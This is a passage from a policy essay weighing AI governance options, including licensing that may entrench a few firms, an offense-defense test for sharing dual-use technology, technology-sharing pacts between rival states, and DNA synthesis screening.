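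Restricting AI to a few firms can entrench them. Officials can inspect five developers more easily than 500, and theft would be less likely with only a few well-guarded companies. But small competitors may not be able to afford licences and security requirements, and the surviving firms would gain customers, profits and political influence. Governments could reduce this effect by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, or by requiring licensed firms to serve all lawful customers on equal terms. Governments would still depend on a few suppliers for both models and expertise.

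Spreading AI widely avoids that dependence but can help attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a test for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Developers should share a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. If it helps attackers more but the harm would stay local, whether to restrict it is debatable.

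The test is sensible, but one general-purpose model can fall on both sides of it. It might help a software company fix flaws within hours and also help a criminal attack a water plant whose operators can't update their machines for years. An open-weight release makes the model available to both at once. A developer could give defenders access a few months early, but that helps only those who can make repairs in that time. Controls on users also have a drawback, since checking who is using AI to plan an attack can lead to surveillance of everybody.

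*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts between rivals in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because both sides benefit. When the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. It would also require Washington to share technology with the country it is trying to keep behind, so it would be hard to combine with a strict policy of denial.

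Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous pathogens, which US federal law doesn't require. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening would make an attack harder whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all, and it wouldn't give any AI company more power. Building large data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would save lives if a rival attacked one, and wouldn't require either side to give up its lead.
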